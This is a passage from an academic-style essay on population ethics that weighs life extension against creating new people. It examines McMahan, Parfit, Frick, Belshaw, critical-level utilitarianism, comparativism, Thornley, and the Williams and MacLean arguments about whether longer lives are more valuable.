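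McMahan replies by imagining two couples, only one of which can have birth control. Any child of the first couple would live for about two years in unremitting pain. A child of the second would probably have a long and unusually happy life, but over 80 years its ordinary pains would add up to slightly more than the first child's. If pleasures do not offset pains, the second couple should get the birth control, and the first couple's child would be born to a life of agony. McMahan doubts that even Benatar could accept this.

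The asymmetry avoids that result because it allows pleasures to offset pains. In *Do not go gentle*, Mogensen argues that people who think the asymmetry makes human extinction desirable misunderstand what it means to be neutral about good lives, and that Benatar makes a similar mistake. But defenders of the asymmetry still need to explain why the good things in a life can cancel the bad ones yet give no reason to create that life. In 2009 McMahan called this combination "strikingly ad hoc" and said he did not know how to justify it.

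By 2013 McMahan had an argument against the view that the good things in a new life count only by cancelling out the bad. Suppose you can create someone who will live to 80, someone else who will live to 60, or nobody. If you create someone, it seems you should choose the first. The extra 20 years must then count as a reason, because they have no further pains to cancel. Most people would say that they count only once you have decided to create someone. McMahan finds this puzzling, because a decision made on a whim would then create a reason. Jonathan Glover had pointed out that picking the best apples does not commit anyone to picking as many as possible. But as McMahan says, someone with no reason to pick apples would have no reason to pick the better ones.

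He adds a more formal argument. Consider two unrelated choices:

- In one, you can create a person who will live to 80 in place of a different person who will live to 60. Most people think creating the longer-lived person is better.
- In the other, you can create a person who will live to 80 or create nobody. Most people think that creating nobody is no worse.

The two people who live to 80 have equally good lives. If a 60-year life is worse than an 80-year life, and creating nobody is not worse than creating an 80-year life, then a happy 60-year life seems worse than nobody existing at all, which is absurd. McMahan admits that the argument may fail if such comparisons are imprecise, because "not worse" need not then mean "at least as good". He still thinks the burden is on defenders of the asymmetry to explain how extra happiness can matter in the first choice but not in the second.

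### How much less a new life would count

McMahan concludes that creating a new person can sometimes be better than saving an existing one, which he called "a depressing point on which to conclude". Discounting noncomparative benefits explains why it is better to save the man of 20. But if the patient would gain only two more years and the new person would live for 80, creating the new person is better unless noncomparative benefits count for less than a fortieth as much. A discount that steep causes trouble in another of his cases, where we can either create someone who lives to 80 in place of someone else who would live to 40, or give a future person five more years. If noncomparative benefits counted for less than an eighth as much, it would be better to give the five years, which McMahan finds difficult to accept. He allows that the discount might be steeper when the alternative is to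 create nobody, but this would only raise the number of years a new person must live for creating them to be better than saving someone.

The discount favours life extension in the pure case, since any discount breaks the tie. It can also reverse Singer's verdict on the drug that doubles lifespans. On Blackford's numbers, each person who takes the drug gains 300 units and displaces a newcomer who would have had 375. For people already alive when the drug arrives, the 300 units are a comparative benefit, so the drug is better if noncomparative benefits count for less than four-fifths as much as comparative ones.

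The discount does not strengthen the case for the drug when we consider later generations. Because the drug would eventually change who is born, all their benefits would be noncomparative. The discount would shrink both totals by the same proportion, so the total with the drug would again be a tenth lower.

### Parfit's objection and his alternative

Parfit used the name "two-tier views" for views like McMahan's, on which comparative benefits count for more. He objected that they rank some outcomes in a circle. Suppose three outcomes are possible:

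| | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome X | Lives to 60 | Lives to 80 | Never exists |
| Outcome Y | Lives to 80 | Never exists | Lives to 60 |
| Outcome Z | Never exists | Lives to 60 | Lives to 80 |

Tom exists in both X and Y, so his extra 20 years in Y are a comparative benefit. X also has a 20-year advantage, but it comes from creating Dick instead of Harry and therefore counts for less. So Y is better than X. By the same reasoning, Z is better than Y because of Harry's extra years, and X is better than Z because of Dick's. Parfit thought it obvious that all three are equally good, since in each of them one person lives to 80 and another to 60.

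Larry Temkin suggested in defence that Y might be better than X when those are the only options, but that all three might be equally good when Z is also available. Parfit answered that how good an outcome is cannot depend on what other outcomes we can bring about. If it is better for ten people to survive than five, that is true whether or not anyone can save them.

But Parfit allowed that what we ought to do can depend on the options. He imagined Jack, who is 70 and about to die. We can either give Jack one more year or ensure that the next person born is someone who will live to 80 instead of someone who will live to 60. Parfit thought the second outcome was better. He also found it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack, just as parents ought to save their own child even if they could save more children of strangers. We would then have a duty to give existing people priority, but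 this would not show that longer lives make a better world. He warned that if every generation favoured its own members in this way, the quality of life might keep falling until together they had wrecked the Earth.

Parfit had another reason to prefer longer lives, which does not require a discount. If Tom lives to 80, that seems better than if Tom and Dick each live to 40, even though the total is the same. Parfit explained this with the principle that an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. In the pure case, life extension gives the same total and twice as much to each person, so it is better. Singer's drug gives each person 80 per cent more and reduces the total by only 10 per cent, so Parfit's principle probably favours it as well. Unlike the discount, this reasoning applies to later generations, since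 it does not require the same people to exist in both outcomes.

Parfit's principle is much better suited to choosing between whole populations than to explaining why a doctor should save a patient. Parfit had suggested to McMahan that saving someone is better in one respect than creating someone, because the benefit goes to a smaller population and so raises the average. McMahan replied that the effect is negligible. In a population of eight billion people who live for 73 years on average, spreading the same total years of life over one more person would shorten the average life by about 0.3 seconds.

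### Frick's comparison with promises

In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) defends the asymmetry by rejecting the idea that well-being is something to promote. He argues that our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on their existing, and compares these reasons to our reasons to keep promises. If you have promised to help a friend move house, you have a reason to do it. But you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them, and you should not make a promise you know you would break.

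Similarly, we should make sure that if we create someone, her life is worth living. A couple meets this requirement by having a happy child or no child, and violates it only by having a miserable one, which gives both halves of the asymmetry. The requirement also offers an answer to McMahan's puzzle about whims, since deciding to make a promise can create a new reason. And it very strongly favors existing people, because it already applies to a patient who needs treatment but can never be a reason to create someone to take her place.

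The comparison with promises seems weakest at the point the argument most relies on, because a kept promise may leave the world no better than if nobody had made it, whereas a happy life contains much that is good for the person living it. Aaron (2022) argues that analogies of this kind fail, and that we cannot infer the asymmetry from the idea that beneficence means acting for people's sake. *Against conditional beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Frick's distinction between reasons that concern states of affairs and reasons that concern people conflates two contrasts. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones, but conclude that it depends on a further, unexplained asymmetry that in effect restates the one it was meant to explain.

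The asymmetry may appeal to people for a simpler reason. Chappell argues in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* that its appeal comes from a difference in how much morality would demand. Having a child takes years of effort, while not having a miserable one usually takes very little. If Chappell is right, people can reasonably deny that anyone has to have children and still accept that the prospect of a happy life is a reason to create someone.

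### Belshaw's challenge to the middle position

Most people think starting a good life is permitted but not required. In *Anti-Natalism and the Asymmetry*, Belshaw (2024) argues that this middle position fails. Every life contains some pain, which is a reason against starting it. If we consider only the new individual, and the pleasures in the life are not a reason in favour, then we should not start it.

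Belshaw recognises that pleasures can make up for pains in some lives, as when someone who wants to live longer may sensibly accept a painful operation. But he thinks this is true only for those who can want a future, which babies and most animals cannot. He concludes that, if we consider only their own interests, there is a reason to end their lives as well as a reason not to start them. The interests of parents and others usually justify having children and keeping them alive. So Belshaw accepts that there is no reason to create happy people, but he denies that there is always a reason to extend an existing life. He thinks there very often is one for adults who want to go on living.

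McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, argues that pleasures can be good for us even if we did not want them in advance. Suppose you could do something now, without sacrificing anything, that would give an infant a better life at 30 if she survives that long. You have a reason to do it, even though she cannot yet want that better life. McMahan thinks there must then also be a reason to help her survive.

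McMahan ranks four kinds of reason. The strongest is the reason not to inflict a comparative harm, followed closely by the reason not to inflict a noncomparative one. The reason to confer a comparative benefit, such as extra years for a patient, is weaker, and the reason to confer a noncomparative benefit by creating someone is the weakest. Giving harms more weight than benefits creates a new problem. Suppose harms count double, and a person's life would contain ten units of good and six of bad. Her life is worth living, but it scores minus two. Creating 100 people like her would score minus 200, which is worse than creating one person whose life contained 50 units of bad and no good, which would score minus 100. McMahan admits that his view may have this implication, known as the sadistic conclusion, though he believes he can resist it.

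In *A Response to McMahan*, Belshaw (2024) says that an infant's future does not give us a reason to save her. If she will be 30 one day, we have a reason to make her life at 30 go well, but it does not follow that we have a reason to make sure she reaches that age. He also accuses McMahan of changing his mind since 2009, when, according to Belshaw, McMahan supported the asymmetry. That seems overstated, since McMahan already called the asymmetry ad hoc in 2009 and had argued against it by 2013.

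Belshaw's best argument is that it is acceptable to tax people to save lives, but not to make unwilling people pay towards creating thousands of happy people on a distant planet. If there were a reason to create them, he argues, requiring people to pay something ought to be acceptable. Many readers will agree, and this supports giving more weight to saving lives than to creating them. But it does not show that there is no reason to create people. Governments do not tax people for every good purpose, and a weak reason might justify a voluntary sacrifice without justifying a compulsory one.

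Roberts would keep the asymmetry without Belshaw's conclusions about babies. She proposes that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. A miserable child's loss counts because she exists and suffers it. A happy child who is never born may miss out on something, but this doesn't count against the outcome because she doesn't exist in it.

McMahan argued that the asymmetry forbids settling a distant planet where most people would be happy and a few miserable, because the misery would count and the happiness would not. Roberts answers that settling it is permissible because each possible settler would face a gamble worth taking. She still ranks the settled planet as worse than an empty one, however good most of the lives on it are, and many people will find that hard to believe.

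She also challenges anyone who thinks new lives count for something, but less than existing ones. She asks whether creating 20 happy kittens would make up for letting a kitten in your hands suffer, and if not, whether 30 or 40 would. She complains that defenders of such two-tier views rarely give a number. This is fair, but the example may persuade partly because of the duty not to abandon an animal in your care, and duties can forbid a trade even when it would produce a better outcome.

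McMahan faces the same difficulty when considering extinction, in a 2024 paper that Roberts quotes. If the reason to create happy people is weak, then the reason to prevent human extinction is weaker than many people believe. But a reason strong enough to explain why extinction would be so terrible would also require people to have children much more often than most would accept. One response is that weak reasons to create each of trillions of possible people could add up to a very strong one, but then the reasons to create enough people could also outweigh the reason to save a patient who wants to live.

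## Two theories that favour longer lives: critical levels and comparative harm

McMahan's discount breaks the tie between longer lives and new ones only for people who exist already or will exist anyway. Two other theories favour longer lives in how they rank outcomes. Critical-level utilitarianism deducts value for every life in a population, while comparativism deducts value whenever people are worse off than they could have been. Arrhenius examined both in the paper that set out the pure case and concluded that we should reject them.

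### A deduction for every life

The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed critical-level utilitarianism in 1984, and John Broome defends a version of it in his book *Weighing Lives* (2004). In its simplest form, the value of a population is

V = (w₁ − k) + (w₂ − k) + … + (wₙ − k)

where w₁, w₂ and so on are again people's lifetime welfare and k is the critical level. If k is zero, this is the total view. If k is positive, even a life worth living makes the world worse if its welfare is below k.

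The table applies the formula to a small version of the pure case, with each year worth one unit and k set at 20.

| | Two lives of 100 years | One life of 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 200 | 200 |
| Deduction | 40 | 20 |
| Value | 160 | 180 |

The gap is k for each additional life, so it is 100 billion units in the full pure case, where replacement adds five billion people.

The formula can also reverse Singer's verdict on the drug that doubles lifespans. On Blackford's numbers, two lives without the drug are worth 750 − 2k and one life with it is worth 675 − k. The drug is therefore better if k is above 75, the value of 15 years at the ordinary happiness of 5. This applies to later generations too, because the formula does not depend on who the people are.

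### Broome's reasons for a positive level

Broome sets zero for a single moment of life at the level where going on living is exactly as good for a person as dying. He thinks this level is very low, perhaps as bad as being in a coma. A whole life at that level has a lifetime welfare of zero. Broome finds it very plausible that it would be better if such a life never started. If he is right, the level of lifetime welfare at which adding a life makes no difference must be above zero.

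Bykvist (2007), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, replies that the life in a coma cannot be bad for the person living it, because every moment of it is neutral for her by definition. It could only be bad impersonally, and Broome suggests elsewhere that it is bad because it is meaningless. But on Broome's theory, only people's welfare and its distribution matter, and we cannot tell from these whether a life has meaning. If the strain of a worthwhile struggle always exactly cancelled out someone's pleasure in looking forward to success, her welfare would be zero at every moment, just like the coma patient's.

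Broome's other reason is that long lives seem valuable. In *The value of living longer*, he compares two countries. Each always has exactly two people alive, all equally well off, but people in one country live twice as long. Compared one day at a time, the countries are identical. Broome still thinks the country with longer lives is better, so the daily comparison must leave something out. He calls the opposing view separatism, and the total view is its simplest version.

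A health statistician might defend the daily comparison by counting each person's life expectancy as part of her welfare every day. Broome tests this with two more imaginary countries, each with two people alive at any time. In the first, everyone lives for two years. In the second, one person always has a three-year life and the other a one-year life. The combined life expectancy of the people alive is always four years in both countries, but every 12 years of life are shared among six people in the first and eight in the second. The statistician's method misses this difference because it counts longer-lived people on more days.

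This is a good argument against measuring the value of longevity with yearly snapshots, but it will not persuade a separatist. Broome acknowledges that someone could defend separatism on philosophical grounds, but rejects it because he finds it implausible.

### How high the level would have to be

Arrhenius argues that the critical-level view favours longer lives only as a side effect of a general preference for concentrating welfare in fewer people. It would rank the outcomes the same way if the smaller population lived for only 100 years but enjoyed each year twice as much. The ranking would also stay the same if the two outcomes had nobody in common, so that choosing replacement would make no one worse off.

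The theory also implies that it is better to concentrate suffering in fewer lives. Suppose each year is worth −1 and k is 20. Two people who suffer for 100 years each have a total value of −240, while one person who suffers for 200 years has a value of −220. If that one person suffered for 215 years, the value would be −235, so the theory would still rank this outcome above the one with two victims, although it contains more suffering and a much worse life.

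Arrhenius suspects that most people who favour longer lives are instead thinking that we should avoid making people worse off when nobody else would benefit. Suppose a couple can either extend their child's life to 80 and have another child who lives to 40, or let the first child die at 40 and have a different second child who lives to 80. On the critical-level view, both options are worth 120 − 2k. Arrhenius thinks most people would prefer to extend the first child's life, because then nobody is worse off than they could have been.

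The theory also has trouble protecting an existing child from replacement. Suppose a couple's child will live for 80 very good years if they have no more children. If they have another baby, the baby will live for 80 very good years but the first child for only 41. Even if k is as high as 40, the second option is better, with a value of 41 compared with 40. The first option is better only if k is above 41.

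The smaller the first child's loss, the higher k must be. If she would live to 70 instead of 80, k must be above 70, and by that standard most people who have ever lived have made the world worse. A defender of the theory can reply that parental duty explains people's reactions to this example. That is reasonable, but it also makes choices of this kind, one of which Broome uses to illustrate the value of longevity, much weaker evidence for a positive critical level.

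### The sadistic conclusion

On any view with a positive critical level, adding people whose lives are bad for them can be better than adding people whose lives are good. Arrhenius calls this the sadistic conclusion, and a high critical level makes the problem worse.

Suppose k is 50. Creating one person who suffers so much that her lifetime welfare is −100 lowers the value of the world by 150. Creating 16 people who each enjoy 40 good years lowers it by 160, so the theory implies that it would be better to create the person who suffers. Arrhenius also identifies a "very sadistic conclusion" that, however many people suffer and however badly, it would be worse to create some larger population of people whose lives are worth living.

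This is easier to accept if k is low, because the lives in the larger population are then barely worth living. But Bykvist points out that a low critical level brings back something close to the repugnant conclusion, since an enormous population with lives just above k can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. He advises Broome to set k at zero and accept the repugnant conclusion. Broome, like Kuruc and Manley, already distrusts people's intuitions about very large numbers.

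Broome responds that the critical level is vague. On a related version of the theory, there is a range of critical levels, and one outcome is better than another only if it is at least as good at every level in the range and better at some. With a range from 0 to 20, life extension is still better in the pure case, because it ties at zero and is better at every other level. With a range from 0 to 50, adding the 16 people with good lives is no longer worse than adding the one who suffers, but it is not better either, which is still hard to believe. With a range from 0 to 100, the theory could not rank the outcomes with and without Singer's drug. Broome admits that a wide range has "incredible" implications of its own. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, in *Population ethics with thresholds*, identify which versions of a related approach avoid the repugnant conclusion and which avoid the sadistic one.

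Defenders can also point out that every theory in this area has drawbacks. Arrhenius (2000) showed in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* that any theory that ranks outcomes by welfare alone and meets three reasonable conditions leads to at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. The sadistic conclusion may therefore be acceptable when k is low, but it seems clearly unacceptable when k is high enough to protect an existing child who would lose ten years.

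### Counting what people could have had

Comparativism tries to capture the thought that critical levels miss. Arrhenius says several people suggested it to him in conversation, including the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Nick Bostrom. On this view, the value of an outcome depends on its total welfare and on how much comparative harm it contains. A person suffers comparative harm if she is worse off than she would have been in another outcome in which she also exists. The simplest version subtracts the harm from the total:

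V = total welfare − comparative harm

In the small version of the pure case, replacement produces 200 units of welfare. The first person lives for 100 years but could have lived for 200, so the harm is 100, which leaves a value of 100. Life extension also produces 200 units, but it harms nobody because the second person never exists, so its value is 200.

Comparativism can also protect people who do not exist yet. Arrhenius imagines a woman having fertility treatment. If she has two embryos implanted, the children will probably live for 100 years each. If she has only one implanted, a new therapy will let that child live for 200 years. That child would exist either way, so comparativism favours the single embryo.

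When the couple must decide which of two children gets a long life, the theory also favours extending the first child's life, as expected. That option is worth 120. Having a longer-lived second child instead is worth only 80, because the first child loses 40 years.

Protecting a child from being replaced altogether is harder. If harm counts as much as welfare, having the new baby is slightly better in Arrhenius's case, with a value of 82 (41 + 80 − 39) against 80. Counting harm about 1.05 times as much as welfare would make the two options equal, and any greater weight would favour the first child. But if that child would lose only ten years, harm would have to count more than seven times as much as welfare to favour them.

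### Cycles and how to avoid them

If comparativism compares outcomes two at a time, it ranks Parfit's three outcomes for Tom, Dick and Harry in a cycle, with each worse than another, because in each one someone who could have lived to 80 lives only to 60.

Lewis shows that pairwise comparisons can also lead steadily downhill. Suppose welfare counts 1.1 times as much if it goes to people who exist in both of the worlds under comparison. Here is a version of his example with names added:

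| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 100 | 50 | Never exists | 150 |
| World 2 | Never exists | 70 | 79 | 149 |
| World 3 | 49 | Never exists | 99 | 148 |
| World 4 | 99 | 48 | Never exists | 147 |

World 2 is better than world 1 because Ben gains 20 and the total falls by only one. World 3 is better than world 2 because of Cal's gain, and world 4 is better than world 3 because of Ann's. But world 4 contains the same two people as world 1, and both are worse off in world 4.

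Arrhenius avoids these results by giving each outcome a single score that takes all the available options into account, so the ranking cannot be circular. Someone suffers comparative harm if she is worse off than in the best outcome available to her. Each of the three outcomes involving Tom, Dick and Harry contains 140 years of life, and in each one man lives 20 years less than he could have. So all three score 120 and are equally good, as Parfit thought they should be.

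The drawback is that the ranking of two outcomes can depend on what else is possible. Suppose a couple can have no child or a child with a lifetime welfare of 1. Having the child is better. If they could instead give the same child a welfare of 5, having her at 1 would harm her by 4 and be worse than having no child. Lewis thinks this result has some intuitive appeal. Parfit rejected any such dependence, but Arrhenius defends comparativists by suggesting that we treat an outcome in one set of options as a different outcome from its counterpart in another set, so that neither is both better and worse than the same thing.

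Another difficulty arises when an outcome would be better for someone but is very unlikely. Suppose we can create Alice with a life of 200 years, Alice with 90 years, or Bea with 80 years. Creating Alice with 90 years scores 90 − 110 = −20, because she loses 110 years. It is therefore worse than creating Bea, even though Alice would live longer than Bea. This is especially strange if the attempt to give Alice 200 years would almost certainly fail.

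Arrhenius suggests measuring harm by the expected welfare each choice gives a person. A one-in-ten chance of 200 years, and otherwise no life, gives Alice an expected 20 years, so guaranteeing her 90 years instead does not harm her. The drawback is that if we took the gamble and it succeeded, we would have harmed her even though she lived 200 years rather than 90. Comparativists can answer that it was wrong to expose her to such a risk, much as it is wrong to drive drunk even if nobody gets hurt.

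### Too little weight or too much

Arrhenius's main objection is that comparativism protects existing people much less than it appears to. Suppose ten people could have excellent long lives, with a lifetime welfare of 10 each, or they could have short lives with a welfare of 1 each and 200 new people would have similar lives.

| | Ten long lives | Ten short lives and 200 new people |
|---|---|---|
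| Total welfare | 100 | 210 |
| Comparative harm | 0 | 90 |
| Value | 100 | 120 |

The ten people lose nine-tenths of their welfare, yet the second outcome is better. Giving harm more weight only raises the number of new people needed to make it better. If harm and welfare count equally, more than 180 are needed, and if harm counts ten times as much, more than 990.

A comparativist could instead say that no amount of welfare can make up for comparative harm. That protects the ten people completely, but it also favours sparing one existing person a pinprick even if a vast number of future people would then have lives barely worth living, in place of different people with excellent lives. Arrhenius concludes that comparativism either supports life extension weakly or has clearly unacceptable implications, and he doubts that there is an acceptable solution.

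A less extreme case shows how the preference for existing people can conflict with equality. A country can adopt an energy policy that lets its present population live to 100 instead of 80, but the resulting waste will shorten later lives to 60. Without the policy, both generations will live to 80, and the later generation will consist of different people. Counting one person from each generation, each option contains 160 years of life, but rejecting the policy scores only 140 because it deprives the present person of 20 years. Adopting the policy would still score higher if the later person lived to only 45, even though lives would then be shorter on average and much less equal.

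Comparativists can reply that they knowingly accept some loss of welfare to avoid harm. Arrhenius compares them to those who may accept a lower total so that people get what they deserve. This is a fair answer to the energy case if harm has moderate weight, but not to the case of the ten people, who are the people comparativists want to protect.

Like McMahan's discount, comparativism gives no priority to longer lives if nobody exists in both outcomes. It then agrees with the total view, so a large enough population living for 50 years could be better than any given population living for 200 years. Some advocates of longer lives may accept this, since they are concerned about people losing out when they could have gone on living.

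### Lewis's objection from too many good options

Lewis found a different problem with scoring outcomes against every available option. In his example, Ann already exists and three other people might exist. They would all have lives worth living, but only one can have an excellent life.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Welfare | Harm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 10 | None | None | None | 10 | 1 | 9 |
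| Option 2 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 23 | 18 | 5 |
| Option 3 | 11 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 23 | 18 | 5 |
| Option 4 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 23 | 18 | 5 |

Options 2, 3 and 4 are better for Ann and contain more than twice as much welfare as option 1, but they score lower because two of the new people could have had excellent lives. If options 1 and 2 were the only ones, option 2 would score 23 and easily win. If option 3 were also available, options 2 and 3 would each score 14 and still win. Adding option 4, which is just as good as options 2 and 3, makes all three worse than leaving Ann alone.

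The problem gets worse as more people and options of the same kind are added. Each addition brings one more unit of welfare and nine more units of harm, so the score of every such option falls by eight. With enough additions, even a population of people in agony could score higher, if it shared no members with the others. Giving harm less weight does not help, because Lewis can increase the difference between the excellent lives and the others.

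Lewis considers measuring harm against the average of what a person could have had, instead of the best. Ben's complaint does seem stronger if every other option would have given him an excellent life than if only one would have. This version ranks options 2, 3 and 4 above option 1. But in another of Lewis's examples, it favours a world of 100 people with a total welfare of 109 over one of 99 people with a total of 198. He allows that some other formula might do better, but thinks it may be too convoluted to reflect what people mean by harm.

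A simpler repair would be to count harm only to people who exist whatever we choose. Ben, Cal and Dee would then have no complaint, and the options that include them would score 23 each. This would preserve the priority for existing people, but we would have to give up the idea that a child who could have had a much better life has a complaint against her parents. It also would not change the result in the case of the ten people, because all ten exist in both outcomes.

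### Where one life ends and another begins

The critical-level view makes one deduction per life, so it needs an account of what counts as one life. Thornley (2024), in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, argues that it has no convincing account, whether it uses a single critical level or a range.

He imagines a machine that replaces some of the cells of a man, Emile, with those of a new person, Leah. At setting 0, Emile walks out unchanged. At setting 1,000, the person who walks out is exactly like Leah. Suppose k is 4. Emile could avoid the machine and have a decent life worth 6 or a great life worth 8. Or he could have a life worth 5 before entering the machine, and the person who comes out could have a further life worth 4.

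| | If Emile survives the machine | If he does not |
|---|---|---|
| Decent life | 2 | 2 |
| Great life | 4 | 4 |
| Life before and after the machine | 5 | 1 |

If there is a precise setting at which Emile ceases to exist, replacing a few more cells turns the best option into the worst. A defender can say that survival matters a great deal on this theory, so we should expect a sudden drop. Thornley replies that survival seems less important once we see that a few severed connections in the brain could determine whether someone survives.

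The deduction could instead rise gradually as the person who comes out resembles Emile less. That avoids the sudden drop, but deciding whom to create could then require historical research. Suppose a future scientist can create either a copy of Tutankhamun with a welfare of 9 or a new person with a welfare of 10. Creating the copy is better if its deduction is below 3, which depends on how closely it resembles the original. The scientist might therefore need to find out details such as whether Tutankhamun liked honey. Critical levels were attractive partly because they seemed to make this kind of research unnecessary. On the average view, by contrast, the value of having a child today can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

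Thornley thinks the best reply is that a life is like a fire. Once it goes out, lighting another in the same place does not bring it back, so any copy of Tutankhamun is a new person. But on this view, if a person's brain and body repeatedly vanished for an instant, their wonderful life would count as a series of very short ones. Each short life would carry a deduction, so a large enough population of such people could be worse than any population with awful lives.

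The theory also faces a problem when people split in two. If it makes a deduction at each split, many good branches of a life can be worse than a population in agony. If it makes no deduction, an enormous number of branches barely worth living can be better than any population with wonderful lives, which is another form of the repugnant conclusion. Thornley concludes that we should become more confident in the total view.

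Radical life extension would raise a question related to the cases of vanishing and splitting people, which is whether a very long life counts as one life or several. A woman of 900 might remember nothing of her first century and share none of the aims she had then. If her 1,000 years count as one life and k is 20, the deduction is 20. If they count as ten successive lives of 100 years, the deduction is 200, the same as for ten separate people, and her longevity has no advantage over replacement. The question also matters for comparativism, since a woman of 90 loses far less by dying if the woman of 900 would have been somebody else.

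The comparison with a fire gives a workable answer for treatments that slow ageing. The same brain would support her consciousness without interruption, so she would have one life however much she changed.

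## Whether added years keep their value

In the pure case a person's 180th year is as good as her 30th, and Singer's drug makes the added years only slightly worse, but both are stipulations. If added years actually lost most of their value, the total view would favour replacement, and dying at 90 would deprive a person of little even if she could have lived to 200.

### Williams and the Makropulos case

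Bernard Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek that Janáček made into an opera. Thanks to an elixir, Elina Makropulos has been 42 for 300 years. Nothing interests her any more, so she refuses to take the elixir again and dies. Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would end up like her. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An endless life is worth wanting only if the person living it would be me, and only if it would appeal to me given what I care about now.
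2. Over that time, my character would either stay much the same or change a great deal.
3. If it stayed the same, I would eventually have done everything that someone like me finds worth doing, and I would become bored or detached.
4. If it changed enough to keep me interested, the later person's aims would be so unlike mine that I would have no reason to want her life.
5. So an endless life is not worth wanting.

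When Williams wrote of boredom (step 3), he meant that a person would run out of categorical desires, the ones that give her a reason to stay alive.

John Martin Fischer replies that Williams overlooked repeatable pleasures, according to a summary on the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020). Some pleasures exhaust themselves. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove she can may never want to climb it again. But people return to good food, sex and music all their lives, and Fischer sees no reason they should ever tire of them if they space them out sensibly. In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) distinguish several kinds of immortality and boredom and argue against Williams on various combinations of the two.

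A defender of Williams can answer that repeatable pleasures don't give people a reason to stay alive. A woman may look forward to chocolate cake for as long as she lives without wanting to stay alive for it. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call desires for one's own pleasures self-focused, and contrast them with desires about other people, such as wanting one's child to enjoy the cake. Desires about other people seem more likely to make someone want to go on living. They are also harder to exhaust, because the people she cares about keep changing and new people keep entering her life.

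Step 4 is also doubtful. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) points out that toddlers have good reason to live well into adulthood, even though they will then pursue things they could never have considered as toddlers. The podcaster Matthew Jernberg, discussing one of Fischer's books, similarly objects that it is too conservative to require our future to resemble our past.

Critics have also accused Williams of holding immortal lives to a higher standard than mortal ones. The philosopher A. G. Gorman thinks a better reading of Williams avoids this objection. In Gorman's view, though, even the best version of the argument shows only that nobody has good reason to bet on enjoying living for ever, although some people with unusual psychological features might. That seems about right, given how little anyone knows. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) goes further, arguing that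 neither side of the debate has firm grounds for its claims.

We can conclude little from this about a life of 100 or 200 years. The claim that desires run out eventually doesn't specify when, and Williams himself thought that people usually have reason to avoid dying sooner. His argument is also less worrying because, as Bailey pointed out, people who found a very long life unbearable could stop the treatment. If Williams is right, they would have a reason to stop at some point, but that wouldn't give them a reason to refuse the treatment from the start.

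On the total view, even a small drop in the value of the added years can make replacement better. Fischer's pleasures would therefore have to stay nearly as good as they were, not just avoid becoming boring.

### Kass and Callahan on a natural span

Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, doubted the value of longer lives as well as immortality. He asked whether a professional tennis player who lived 25 per cent longer would enjoy playing 25 per cent more tennis. He also thought that knowing our time is short makes us take life seriously, and that people who could always put things off would achieve and love less.

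De Grey quotes a related claim from the Council's report on ageing, that our dedication to what we do relies partly on a sense that we are using ourselves up, in a process "destined to result in our complete expenditure". The Council added that a life without this sense would probably be quite different, but not necessarily worse. De Grey's complaint that this raises a fear without defending it is fair, but he dismisses the claim as preposterous without arguing against it.

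He could reasonably argue that people who never aged would still die, so they would still have to choose what to do with their time. A deadline several centuries away might motivate them less, but 20 more years would hardly remove the deadline. Kuruc and Manley add that psychological research conflicts with the idea that death gives life meaning. Reminders of death appear to threaten people's sense of meaning, and some people respond by identifying more strongly with an ideology or worldview.

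Callahan's argument relies less on motivation. In *Setting Limits* (1987), he described a natural life span as one in which a person has had time to achieve most of what life offers, so that her death, though sad, is relatively acceptable. He thought people generally reached this point by their late seventies or early eighties. By then they have usually worked, loved and raised any children they wanted.

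Kuruc and Manley reply with a thought experiment. Suppose humans had evolved to age 20 years later, so that the decline we now suffer at 70 began at 90. Nobody would propose making people age earlier to give their lives more meaning. If a strange virus threatened to make us age earlier, we would "move mountains to find a cure". They suspect that 80-odd years seems like the right length for a life only because we are used to it.

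It seems wrong to let the virus shorten children's lives, even though they have no plans yet for the extra 20 years. This answers the objection that losing those years would be worse than never having had them because people in that world would have made plans for them. The thought experiment is therefore a strong reply to anyone who says that a longer healthy life would be worse. It is less effective against Callahan, who can agree that 100 years would be better than 80 and still deny that society must provide the extra 20.

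### MacLean's argument that a full life is enough

The philosopher Douglas MacLean makes the most careful recent case for a normal span in *Longevity* (*Journal of Practical Ethics*, 2024). He rejects Williams's argument because he thinks people can keep enjoying *Pride and Prejudice* if they wait long enough between readings. He accepts that a healthy 80-year-old can have good reasons to want more life, but denies that getting it would usually make her life more valuable.

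MacLean argues that enjoyable experiences do not simply add up. Nobody reflecting on a friend's death thinks his life was worse because of a toothache 20 years ago, or that one more weekend at the beach would have made it better. Two weeks in Spain can be a complete holiday, and a third enjoyable week need not make it a better one.

He says much the same about achievements. When experts identify another Rembrandt, they do not think more highly of Rembrandt as an artist unless the picture reveals something new. Manet's last paintings, of flowers in glass vases, did add to the value of his life, because they were unlike anything he had done before. MacLean thinks such late achievements are rare. In his view, if Aunt Tillie and Uncle Joe both had full and happy lives, Tillie's six extra years make no difference to the value of their lives.

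MacLean then compares two worlds with equal, constant populations. In one, everyone lives in good health to 80 and then dies quickly. In the other, everyone lives to 100. People in the second world are more likely to know their great-grandchildren, but the first has more young people and newcomers over time. He prefers the first and concludes that longevity in itself has no value.

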